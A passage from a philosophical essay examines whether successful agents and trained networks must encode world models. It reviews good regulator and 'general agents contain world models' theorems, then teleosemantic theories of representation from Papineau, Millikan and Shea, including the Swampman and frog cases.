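Other theorists accept a weaker notion of a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model. For Ruffini, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the shortest possible description of the world shorter. The number of bits saved, M, is the information they share. Ruffini measures how much the regulator simplifies the world's output by Δ, the drop in the length of the shortest program that could produce that output. If we favour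 simpler explanations from the start, the probability of a given pairing of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). When Δ is 20 bits and the pair share no information, this upper limit is about a millionth of the constant. This is a version of the information claim, and the information could be in the regulator's fixed wiring rather than in any state that varies with the world.

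### Wentworth's repair

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth instead looked for conditions under which a regulator would have to build a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth first assumes that the regulator receives data X rather than seeing S directly, and that it tries to maximise expected utility, the average value of its results, rather than minimise entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then bases its choices only on the probabilities of S's possible states given X. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for entropy, which Wentworth had left open. But these results show only that the regulator *behaves* as if it worked out those probabilities.

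Wentworth splits the regulator's information into two parts in order to draw a conclusion about its internal structure. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary, M. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and it must act on M and Y alone. The theorem requires M to be as small as possible without making the regulator's choices any worse.

Suppose someone looks at the morning sky, writes a note and then forgets the sky. Later a bookmaker offers them a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price they could not have predicted. The chance of rain is 30% after one sky and 40% after another. If the ticket costs 35p, they should buy it after the second sky but not after the first, so these skies need different notes. If two skies look different but the chance of rain is 30% after both, the best decision is the same at every price, so they can share a note. The smallest set of notes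 that always allows the best decision therefore has exactly one note for each probability of rain.

In general, M must correspond one to one with the probabilities of the states of S given X if, whenever two sets of probabilities differ, at least one possible task calls for different choices. If the ticket always cost 50p, the same note would do for 30% and 40%, since the right decision would be to refuse in both cases. A regulator with a narrow range of tasks can therefore succeed with a much cruder summary. Jonathan Richens and colleagues later proved a theorem that also relies on a wide range of goals, but allows imperfect performance.

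Wentworth's result is an improvement because M is an internal state that persists after the data is gone, and the regulator's choices depend on it. Under these conditions, success requires the use claim to be true.

The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. Real learned systems are not perfectly optimal, and they rarely have to store as little as possible. Without that requirement, M could be a complete copy of X. The Othello network has access to the full list of moves for each prediction, so the theorem does not imply that it stores a summary of the board.

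The theorem also does not specify how M encodes the probabilities. The person with the notes could number them arbitrarily and use a table that gives the right decision for every combination of note and price. This would meet all of Wentworth's conditions, so the theorem allows lookup tables as long as their entries distinguish the probabilities that matter.

None of these theorems establishes the aboutness claim. Wentworth's theorem assumes that the regulator is optimal, so M always matches the probabilities that the data supports. The theorem therefore does not specify what would make M wrong, or why M would be wrong about the rain rather than the sky.

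## Proofs that generally capable agents must encode their environment

Wentworth's theorem covers only regulators that are perfectly optimal and store as little as possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that needs neither condition. If an agent does reasonably well at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal approximately how its environment works. They conclude that an agent cannot be trained to be generally capable without learning a world model.

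### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in their proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. A transition probability is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent always observes the current state, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. They define a world model as any estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error. This is more than a record of the current state, such as the position on an Othello board, because it covers what each action would do.

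A simple goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of simple goals, and a goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the option more likely to work.

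A failure rate, δ, measures the agent's competence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 40% of the time. The failure rate is a form of regret, which is how far an agent's success falls short of the best achievable.

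### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Suppose a robot is in front of a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. Its task is to push the door 100 times, closing it whenever it opens. Before it starts, it must press one of two buttons. If it presses green, it succeeds only if the door opens at most k times. If it presses red, it succeeds only if the door opens more than k times.

Someone who doesn't know how often the door opens can find out by setting this task with different values of k and watching which button the robot presses. When k is 0, red is almost certain to win, and when k is 100, green cannot lose. Somewhere in between, a competent robot has to switch. The chances near the switch come from the binomial distribution:

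| k | Chance of at most k openings (green) | Chance of more than k (red) | Optimal choice | Choices allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.296 | 0.704 | Red | Red |
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 | Red | Either |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | Red | Either |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | Green | Either |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 | Green | Either |
| 32 | 0.711 | 0.289 | Green | Green |

An optimal robot switches to green at k = 30, so we estimate the probability as 30/100, or 0.3. An optimal robot would switch at exactly 30 only if the true probability were between about 0.296 and 0.306. A robot with δ = 0.5 may press the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one, so it could first choose green anywhere from 28 to 32, and our estimate would still be within 0.02 of the truth. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives all the transition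 probabilities.

Theorem 1 generalises this. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, then for any agent with failure rate δ on goals of depth up to n,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The n in this formula is the depth of the goal, not the number of tries. Each try counts as two sub-goals, first reaching and pushing the door, then getting the required outcome. The button adds one more, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201, and a depth of 101 allows only 50 tries. With p = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one with δ = 0.5. At depth 201, these limits fall to about 0.046 and 0.065. The table gives a better estimate than the formula because the general proof uses a cruder inequality.

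Under this bound, even a poor agent reveals a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the error for the door falls to 0.05 at a depth of about 1,700. The bound also allows a competent agent to treat rare events as impossible. If p is 0.001, the error for an optimal agent at depth 101 could be about 0.0045, more than four times p itself.

The first consequence is weaker than it sounds, because few agents could keep the same failure rate as their goals got longer. An agent that does one task 99% as well as possible does 300 of them in a row only about 5% as well as possible. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent without memory must be optimal to keep a fixed failure rate below 1 for goals of every length. The paper instead tests an agent on goals that depend on a single transition. If the agent does well on these, its error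 for that transition can be bounded, however badly it does elsewhere. The procedure needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it can certify what an agent has learned but cannot be used to discover how the environment works.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if an agent's goals all concern only the next step, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to lead to the target. If pushing opens a door more often than pulling, it should push, whether the chances are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

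The agent's choices still carry some information about the environment, since they show that pushing is at least as good as pulling. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, treat all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely and calculate how much we learn from being told which policy is optimal for a single reward function. The amount is the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. This holds for any reward that differs between states, and even for an agent that cares about only one step, provided it might start in any state.

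For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits, which is very little compared with the 1,900 independent probabilities needed to describe the environment fully. A policy of this type can't carry more than that, because it assigns one of 5 actions to each of 20 states and there are only 5^20 ways to do so. So succeeding at one goal requires some information about the world, but far less than succeeding at many. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

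### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

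These agents violated the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average, which suggests that the assumptions are stronger than necessary.

But each agent had been built to learn an explicit model of the transitions and to plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that is already there. It seems to do this very well, since most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03. The experiment doesn't test the more surprising claim, that an agent built *without* a model would end up containing one, which only the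 proof supports.

### Changes in the environment

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that agents that cope with changes to the environment, rather than with new goals, must have learned a model of what causes what.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but on 80% of the days when a barometer's needle is low. An agent that has learned only this correlation will bet on rain whenever the needle is low. If someone then jams the needle in the low position, the chance of rain when the needle is low falls to 30% and the agent loses most of its bets. To bet well both before and after the change, its policy has to reflect that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round.

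Richens and Everitt consider changes that fix a variable, shift it or otherwise alter it without regard to the others, and random mixtures of such changes. For almost all decision problems that meet their conditions, the optimal decisions under all these changes determine the full causal structure behind the outcome, along with its probabilities. The proof, which resembles the trick with the door, varies the proportions in a mixture of two changes and finds the point at which the best decision flips. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to it, and the recovered structure may lack weak causal links.

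The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for forecasting or classifying images, but not for a robot that opens doors. The proof's idealised setting also gives the agent a separate policy for each change, as if it always knew which change had occurred. This is a strong assumption, since noticing that the needle has jammed may be the hardest part.

The agents in the two theorems need different knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without any information about which of two simultaneous features causes the other. An agent does need that information to cope with changes to those features.

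### Random choices and hidden states

The error limit of 0.092 for δ = 0.5 depends on the 2025 theorem's assumption that the agent never chooses randomly. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its button, and then did its best, would succeed at least half as often as an optimal robot, because the chances for the two buttons add up to 1. It would therefore satisfy δ = 0.5 on these tasks, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

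*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly, provided δ is less than 0.5. The error still shrinks to zero as the goals get longer, though the bounds on it are looser.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose randomly. Suppose the robot can bet either that the door will open on a single push, or that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. The door has a 0.3 chance of opening on one push, a 0.343 chance of staying shut for three, and a 0.240 chance of staying shut for four. An optimal robot therefore prefers "shut three times" to "open once", but "open once" to "shut four times". From those two choices alone, an observer can infer that the probability of the door opening on a single push is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

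Another extension, to agents that can't fully observe their environment, is weaker than its title suggests. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. A blind robot could wander at random until it had pushed the door 100 times, without ever knowing where it was. To choose the right button, it would only need the probability that the door opens. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, an optimal agent would not need this information. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

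### What a table of answers would satisfy

All of these results recover facts about the environment from the agent's policy, which maps its observations and goal to actions. They don't use any information about the agent's internal workings. Suppose the robot just had a table with one entry for each k from 0 to 100, "red" for 0 to 29 and "green" for the rest. It would choose perfectly, and an observer could work out from its choices that the door opens 30% of the time.

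No entry in the table contains the number 0.3, and the robot never calculates it. The information is in where the entries change from red to green, but the robot reads only one entry for each task and never compares entries. So the information claim is true of the table, but the theorem does not establish the use claim, and we have found no internal state that both corresponds to the probability and guides the robot's choice.

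A defender could reasonably reply that no real agent could store an answer for every goal, since, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. But this reply repeats Poldrack's storage argument, and the theorem adds nothing to it. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition, and a table could hold that many. Ruling out tables also would not show how the agent produces its answers.

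Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They go further by claiming that a capable network's activations must encode a world model because the policy is a function of those activations. That is true only of the activations across all goals taken together. For any single goal, the activations need to determine only the next action. The complete pattern of answers depends on the network's parameters, which stay the same whatever state the door is in.

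Theorem 1 avoids some weaknesses of earlier results. A constant policy, which can count as a model under the good regulator theorem, would fail at these goals. Savage's theorem in decision theory assigns beliefs to an agent whose choices are consistent, whether or not those beliefs are true, whereas Theorem 1 recovers the environment's actual probabilities. Unlike a probe, the recovery procedure is not trained, so it cannot have learned the environment's rules from examples.

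Like Wentworth's theorem, though, Theorem 1 assumes that the agent succeeds. Such an agent cannot be badly wrong about its environment, so the theorem does not support the aboutness claim. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is false. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

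### What an agent must remember

Theorems about memory come closer to establishing the use claim, because they concern a state inside the agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that may choose randomly, see only part of their environment and do well only on average. Their choices depend on the past only through a memory, M. Each task is a bet on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions.

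A robot returns to a door and has to bet on whether it will open. Half the time, the robot earlier saw someone lock the door, and the chance that it will open is 0.2. The other half, it saw someone unlock the door, and the chance is 0.8. The door now looks the same in both cases. If the robot's memory M is also the same in both, the robot has to bet the same way in both, or choose at random with the same odds, and it will win half its bets on average. A robot that could distinguish the cases would win 80%. The robot with the same memory in both cases therefore has a regret of 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5%, and any robot with a lower regret must have a memory that differs between the cases at least some of the time.

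Nayebi proves this in general. Merging two histories substantially hurts an agent's performance when the best bets for them are opposite and the odds are clear. If the chances were 0.49 and 0.51, merging the histories would lower performance by less than 2%, so a good agent could ignore the difference. As with the rain ticket, it could also ignore the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, unless the tasks let it choose between the bet and a lottery with varying odds. Unlike Wentworth's regulator, Nayebi's agent needn't be optimal or keep its memory as small as possible.

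Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that must work out which of several environments it is in. If two environments require incompatible actions at the same place, a nearly optimal agent's memory must tend to differ between them when the agent reaches that place. This theorem drops the assumption that the agent always knows what has changed.

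They tested the idea in ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is up or down, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and it can discover this only by trying one. An agent without memory reached its goal 19% of the time. Agents whose networks carried a memory from step to step succeeded 75% or 78% of the time, depending on whether they also received their previous actions, and an agent that received the last few steps directly succeeded 88% of the time. An agent that had no memory but was told whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

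Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple probe to detect from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any agent, as expected, because nothing in the corridor indicates whether the controls are swapped. When the agents returned after trying one direction, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for those with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

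These results fit the theorem, but they don't confirm every part of it. The theorem explains why an agent without memory cannot do better than 50%, which it could achieve by always guessing. It does not explain a score of 19%, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals during training. Training difficulties probably also held back the agents with memory, since one of them succeeded only 78% of the time even when told which controls were in force.

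A second theorem in the same paper states that the agent's memory can be decoded into a model of what its actions will do next. It assumes that the memory is already good enough to estimate the value of goals designed to test exactly those predictions. The conclusion is therefore close to the assumption, much as in Wonham's general principle.

The first theorem and Nayebi's go beyond the 2025 result. M has to differ when hidden facts call for different actions, and the agent's choices depend on the past only through M, so the use claim is true for those facts. But neither theorem limits how much the agent stores, so M could still be a complete record of everything the agent has observed, with a table that gives an action for each record.

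ForkWorld also shows how such a memory could be wrong. If someone swapped the controls after the agent had tried them, its memory would stay the same and the agent would go the wrong way. It is natural to say that the memory misrepresents the controls, but one could also say that it correctly records what happened last time. The theorem cannot settle which description is right, because it assumes that the controls never change during an episode.

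## Theories that define representation by its role in success

Whether the ForkWorld agent's out-of-date memory misrepresents the controls depends on what makes a state about one thing and not another. According to one family of theories, an internal state is, roughly, about a condition if the match between the two explains why the system gets good results. Anyone who accepts such a theory can try to argue all the way from success to the aboutness claim.

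### Success semantics

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that this makes the chicken's state a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, in a theory called success semantics. Whyte's central claim is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the agent's desires. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) examines this claim in detail.

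Suppose Anna wants a biscuit, and this desire combines with some belief to make her open the kitchen cupboard. She will get one if there are biscuits in the cupboard, and otherwise she won't. So the belief is that there are biscuits in the cupboard. If her flatmate has eaten them all, her action fails and her belief is false.

Anna's success also depends on her other beliefs, such as where the kitchen is. Defenders of the theory reply that her belief that there are biscuits in the cupboard contributes to many other actions, such as leaving biscuits off her shopping list and sending a hungry guest to the cupboard. The belief's content, they say, is the condition that accounts for its contribution to all of these actions, much as several equations can fix the value of one unknown.

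A locked cupboard is a harder case, because Anna could fail even if all her beliefs about the biscuits and the kitchen are true. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay argues that this doesn't help, because Anna only needs to think she has a chance of succeeding to be motivated, and that thought can be true even if she fails. If we instead credit her with whatever further belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition. Nanay keeps the theory only for the simple states that directly guide movement.

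The theory also has a circularity problem. It explains what Anna's belief is about only if we already know what she wants. But if what she wants is whatever her actions would achieve if her beliefs were true, we first need to know what she believes. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns. We could say that Anna wants a biscuit and believes there are biscuits in the cupboard, or that she wants a candle and believes there are candles in it. On either reading, her action will satisfy her desire if her belief is true, so we can't use the theory to decide which reading is correct.

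The obvious reply is to define what desires are for without mentioning beliefs. Whyte proposed that the most basic desires are for whatever makes them go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. If Anna's craving stops when she eats a biscuit, and she is more likely to open the cupboard the next time she has it, it was a craving for biscuits. Papineau doubts that either test works in general, because eating salted peanuts can make people want more of them, and people can often satisfy a desire by deliberate planning without reinforcing the means they used.

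### Biological function

Papineau breaks the circle by appealing to biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, since animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors. In the same way, hunger is a desire for food if selection favoured hunger because it led animals to eat. Once we know what a desire is for, Whyte's formula gives the content of the beliefs that help to satisfy it.

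Ruth Millikan had developed a related theory in 1984. *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation* (Polo Camacho and Symons, 2021) describes it as an attempt to explain the puzzling features of representations by their biological role in organisms' lives. Millikan starts with the system that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. Honeybees are her best-known example. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance to the vertical matches the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. Other bees respond by flying that way. Selection favoured this response because it led bees to nectar, so the dance means that there is nectar in that direction. If the flowers have died and there is no nectar there, the dance is false.

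The same account covers messages that no bee has sent before. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees. Such a dance would still have content, because selection favoured a general rule linking angles to directions rather than a separate response to each angle.

Papineau's later chapter *Teleosemantics*, named after the usual term for theories of this kind, restates the view more simply. A representation is a state whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit a certain condition, and it is true if that condition holds. For example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and each call prompts a different response. The eagle call is about eagles because its function is to make monkeys do what is appropriate when an eagle is near.

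One objection is that some beliefs may be useful *because* they are false. Suppose selection has disposed people to believe before a fight that they won't get hurt, since those who believe it don't flinch. The belief then serves its purpose even when they are about to get hurt, so on these theories it seems the belief could be true even if they do get hurt. Papineau replies that the normal function of beliefs is to help people get what they want, and that preventing flinching is a special function that bypasses this. A coward who wants above all to get through the fight unhurt will get his wish only if the belief is true. This seems right, but it means that we have to decide which of a state's useful effects count before we can use them to determine its content.

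Teleosemantics can apply to learned systems because Papineau counts learning within a lifetime as a kind of selection. If a pigeon keeps pressing a bar because doing so has produced food, the pressing has the purpose of getting food, even though pigeons did not evolve to press bars.

Critics complain that the theory implies that representations are almost everywhere. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims away from light, and selection favoured this response because it helped paramecia survive. The paramecium's inner state therefore meets the usual conditions for representing light, though many philosophers would say that the organism merely reacts to it. De Souza Filho's *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* adds the condition that the state must stay the same when the object does, even if the stimulation from the object changes. Human vision meets this condition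 when a plate still looks round from different angles.

### Shea's two conditions

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) offers the most detailed theory of this kind. It applies to the simpler states that cognitive scientists study, such as those that control reaching, and not to conscious beliefs. An earlier paper, *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013), explains the purpose of such a theory. In principle, we could trace every movement a system makes to its internal causes without mentioning content. But this description would be the same wherever we put the system, so it would not explain why the movements achieve anything in the outside world. Content explains this by linking internal states to the things the system has to deal with. Shea regards this link as a real property of the system, though Frances Egan has objected that it is only a way of describing the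 mechanism.

The first condition concerns the system's results. Shea calls an outcome a *task function* if it is both robust and stabilised.

- **Robust.** The system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of external conditions that could have affected its success.
- **Stabilised.** The system produces the outcome now partly because of what the same outcome did in the past. Natural selection may have favoured it, learning with feedback may have strengthened it, or it may have kept the organism alive.

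The mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food and comes back for it, meets both requirements. It can find its food from different starting points, and doing so has kept it alive and strengthened the habit. A ball that constantly shakes itself would also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea doesn't count this as robust, because the ball does the same thing whatever its circumstances.

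Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. But a designer's intentions are already about something, so they can't explain where aboutness comes from. Shea therefore sets design aside when explaining original content.

The second condition is that the system produces these outcomes by using exploitable relations between its internal states and the world. The simplest such relation is correlation, the statistical dependence behind the information claim. A correlation is exploitable only if the internal state raises the probability of some state of affairs throughout a region, or lowers it throughout, and does so for a single reason. Suppose a certain shade of green indicates harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, a plant toxin in leaves. Someone who got ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by accident, because the two correlations have different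 causes.

The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states match relations between things in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Rats have "place cells", each active when the animal is in a particular location. If the connections between these cells match the layout of a maze, a rat could use them to plan a route. But almost any two structures match in some way, so Shea requires the system to use the correspondence to perform its task.

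Together, the two requirements mean that a state represents a condition if its correlation or correspondence with that condition directly explains how the system achieves its task functions. "Directly" means that the explanation doesn't depend on a correlation between that condition and something else.

### A robot that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the theory with a simple robot that moves along a line. Its internal state r tracks its position, and t holds the position of a charger. The robot subtracts r from t to get δ, its distance from the charger, and uses δ to set its speed, a.

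Suppose the charger is at 10 metres, the robot is at 4 metres, and its speed in metres per second is half of δ. The last column shows what happens if a fault makes r two metres too high.

| State | What it tracks | Normal value | Value with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Robot's position | 4 | 6 |
| t | Charger's position | 10 | 10 |
| δ = t − r | Distance to the charger | 6 | 4 |
| a = δ/2 | Speed | 3 | 2 |

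Without the fault, the robot slows as it approaches the charger and stops there. With the fault, r reaches 10 when the robot is at 8 metres, so the robot stops two metres short. The natural explanation is that r misrepresented the robot's position.

But this counts as a failure only if the robot was supposed to reach the charger. Shea supposes that t at first changes at random, sending the robot to one place after another. Eventually the robot happens to stop at the charger, and recharging locks t at its current value. From then on, the robot goes to the charger because going there in the past fixed t, so reaching the charger is a stabilised outcome. This outcome is also robust, since the robot gets there from many starting points and after someone pushes it off course. Before the first recharge, stopping at 8 metres would have been no more of a mistake than stopping at 10.

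The robot's states correlate with more than its position. If a lamp at one end of the line gives light that fades with distance, r also correlates with the brightness at the robot's location. But this correlation would help explain the robot's success only because brightness correlates with position, so r represents position, not brightness.

### A network trained by feedback

The cancer-detecting network that Pizzochero and Ratti trained can serve as a test case. Suppose its task is to tell cancerous tissue from healthy tissue. It does this robustly, since it correctly sorts many different images, including images from a hospital that stains its slides differently. The outcome is also stabilised, because training changed the network whenever its answer was wrong. Shea allows for this kind of learning, in which the bad results of other behaviour strengthen the right behaviour. It doesn't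 matter that training has ended, since a task function depends on the past.

The condition on internal states is harder to check, because the network's record doesn't show whether some state correlates with cancer and helps to produce the answer. A lookup table that engineers had corrected entry by entry could have the same task function without meeting this condition. Shea accepts that systems can perform task functions without representing anything, so the theory does not support premise 3, that successful systems encode their domains. Instead, it connects the use claim to the aboutness claim. If experiments show that a trained network uses a state that corresponds to its domain, and that this explains its success, then on Shea's theory the state is about the domain.

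In the network that recognises boats by the water around them, the deciding state correlates with water. That correlation explains the network's success only because boats are usually on water, whereas the state's correlation with boats explains it directly. By Shea's rule, the state therefore seems to represent boats, and to misrepresent a stretch of empty sea as containing one. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel deny that such a network even quasi-represents boats. On Shea's theory, a state can be about boats even if the network has learned almost nothing about what boats are like, so establishing the aboutness claim in this sense would not rule out shortcuts.

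### Flies, food and small dark things

The standard problem for these theories concerns a frog that snaps its tongue at passing insects. A certain state in its visual system triggers the snap. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so the state could mean any of the three. Each reading gives a different verdict on what counts as a mistake:

| What the frog snaps at | State means "fly" | State means "food" | State means "small dark thing" |
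|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Edible beetle | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| Lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

Natural selection alone doesn't determine which reading is right, because frogs with this state caught flies, food and small dark things all at once. Millikan looks at what the state's consumer needs and answers "food". Karen Neander looks at what the visual system responds to and favours something like "small, dark and moving". Shea requires a direct explanation, which leads to an answer close to Millikan's. The state's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains directly why frogs survived, while its correlation with small dark things explains it only if we add that those things were nutritious.

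This is a reasonable way to exclude "small dark thing", but it still leaves more than one answer. Shea admits that the robot's t could equally well represent the position of a charger or of "something worth reaching". These are always the same place in the robot's world, so nothing about the robot's history or mechanism favours one description. Bergman (2024) argues that teleosemantics can accept this kind of indeterminacy, which seems right for frogs and simple robots. It would be strange if a frog's visual system distinguished "fly" from "flying food" as sharply as English does.

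It is harder to leave a state's content unsettled when that content determines whether the system has made an error people care about. Suppose the pathologists who labelled the cancer network's training images had all mistaken one harmless kind of tissue for cancer, and the network learned to flag it too. Flagging this tissue is an error if the network's state represents cancer, but correct if it represents what pathologists would *call* cancer. The feedback depended directly on the labels and only indirectly on the disease, so Shea's preference for direct explanations seems to favour the second reading, though the engineers would presumably prefer the first.

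### Systems without a past

Another objection comes from Donald Davidson, who imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would, but nothing has selected or trained any of his states. If content depends on history, Swampman has no thoughts about anything, a conclusion many people find absurd.

Papineau (2022) replies that representation is a natural kind, and that a history of selection is part of its nature. On this view, our first impressions don't settle whether Swampman has any representations. An animal on another planet could look exactly like a tiger without being one, because being a tiger depends on ancestry. The comparison supports his view only if representation also depends on history. If representation is more like magnetism, an exact copy of something that has it will have it too, whatever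 the copy's past.

Shea's theory has the milder consequence that Swampman represents nothing at first, but begins to once his actions have helped to keep him alive or he has learned from their results. Shea defends the claim that Swampman represents nothing at first by imagining two monkeys created by lightning. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. At the moment of creation, the second monkey has no task of getting grapes, so it is not failing at anything, though we want to say that it is making a mistake. Soon afterwards, eating grapes has helped to sustain the first monkey and its habit of reaching for them, while missing them has done nothing for the second.

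This is a good reason to think that *error* needs a history, but it is less clear that the explanation of success does. The first monkey gets its first grape for the same reason as an ordinary monkey, because a state in its brain matched the grape's position and guided its arm. Rowbottom and colleagues made the same point about an accidental copy of AlphaFold2. If they are right, an accidental copy would share whatever explains a system's present success. On Shea's theory, though, the copy would not at first share the system's content. The argument from success can therefore establish, at most, the part of representation that doesn't depend on history. To establish the aboutness claim, we also have to know how the system came to be as it is.

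Some philosophers avoid this by basing a state's function on what it would do for the system now or in the future. Shea objects that this creates far too many functions, because almost any behaviour would be useful in some circumstances. He also objects that future benefits can't explain a system's current behaviour. The essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* presents the issue as a choice between a historical notion of optimisation, which excludes Swampman, and a structural one, which includes him.

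Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, attacks the link between content and success more directly. Cognitive scientists explain many kinds of behaviour that are neither successes nor failures. For example, people who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "lamp" when asked to name furniture. The explanation will probably mention representations of words, but saying "lamp" is not a success. Shea could reply that these representations got their content from tasks such as reading and kept it in other settings. Rupert doubts that Shea can give this reply, because Shea counts two internal states as the same representation only if the system processes them in the same way, and it may process them differently in different settings.

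Copying a trained neural network to another computer differs from the Swampman case, because the copy has its weights as a result of the training that produced them in the original. Shea lets task functions belong to lineages of systems as well as to individuals, so it seems natural for the copy to inherit the original's history.

The real counterpart of Swampman would be a network whose parameters were set at random and happened to match those of a trained one. With a million 16-bit parameters, the chance of an exact match is about one in 10^4,800,000, so this will never happen, but it still raises a problem for these theories. If nobody trained the network further, it would never learn from feedback, and it isn't an organism that could keep itself alive. Without designers or users to give it a purpose, it could match a champion Othello network move for move for years without its states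 being about anything, even though the states of a trained network with the same parameters could have content the whole time.

### Training, designers or deployment

Even for an ordinary network, philosophers disagree about where its functions come from. Many think they come from training, and that a state represents a feature of the world if training favoured the state for carrying information about that feature. Since training usually adjusts all of a network's parameters together, it may be hard to say what training favoured any single part for. Shea's theory reduces this problem by giving task functions to the outputs of the whole system. The internal states then get their contents from how they help produce those outputs.

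Theories also differ on why training can create functions. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends Millikan's view that traits acquired in a lifetime can have derived functions. A learned habit, for example, can derive its function from the function of the learning mechanism that produced it. That mechanism evolved in animals but was written by engineers in neural networks, so on this view a trained network's functions might depend on what the engineers intended. Shea holds that learning with feedback can create a function by itself, whatever the origin of the learning mechanism.

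Others think networks are artefacts and should get their functions from people, as hammers do. Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because they don't know what the parts do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted the concrete to last, and the minerals served that purpose. Similarly, a part of a network has a "deployment function" if it contributes to what people design, deploy or use the whole network to do.

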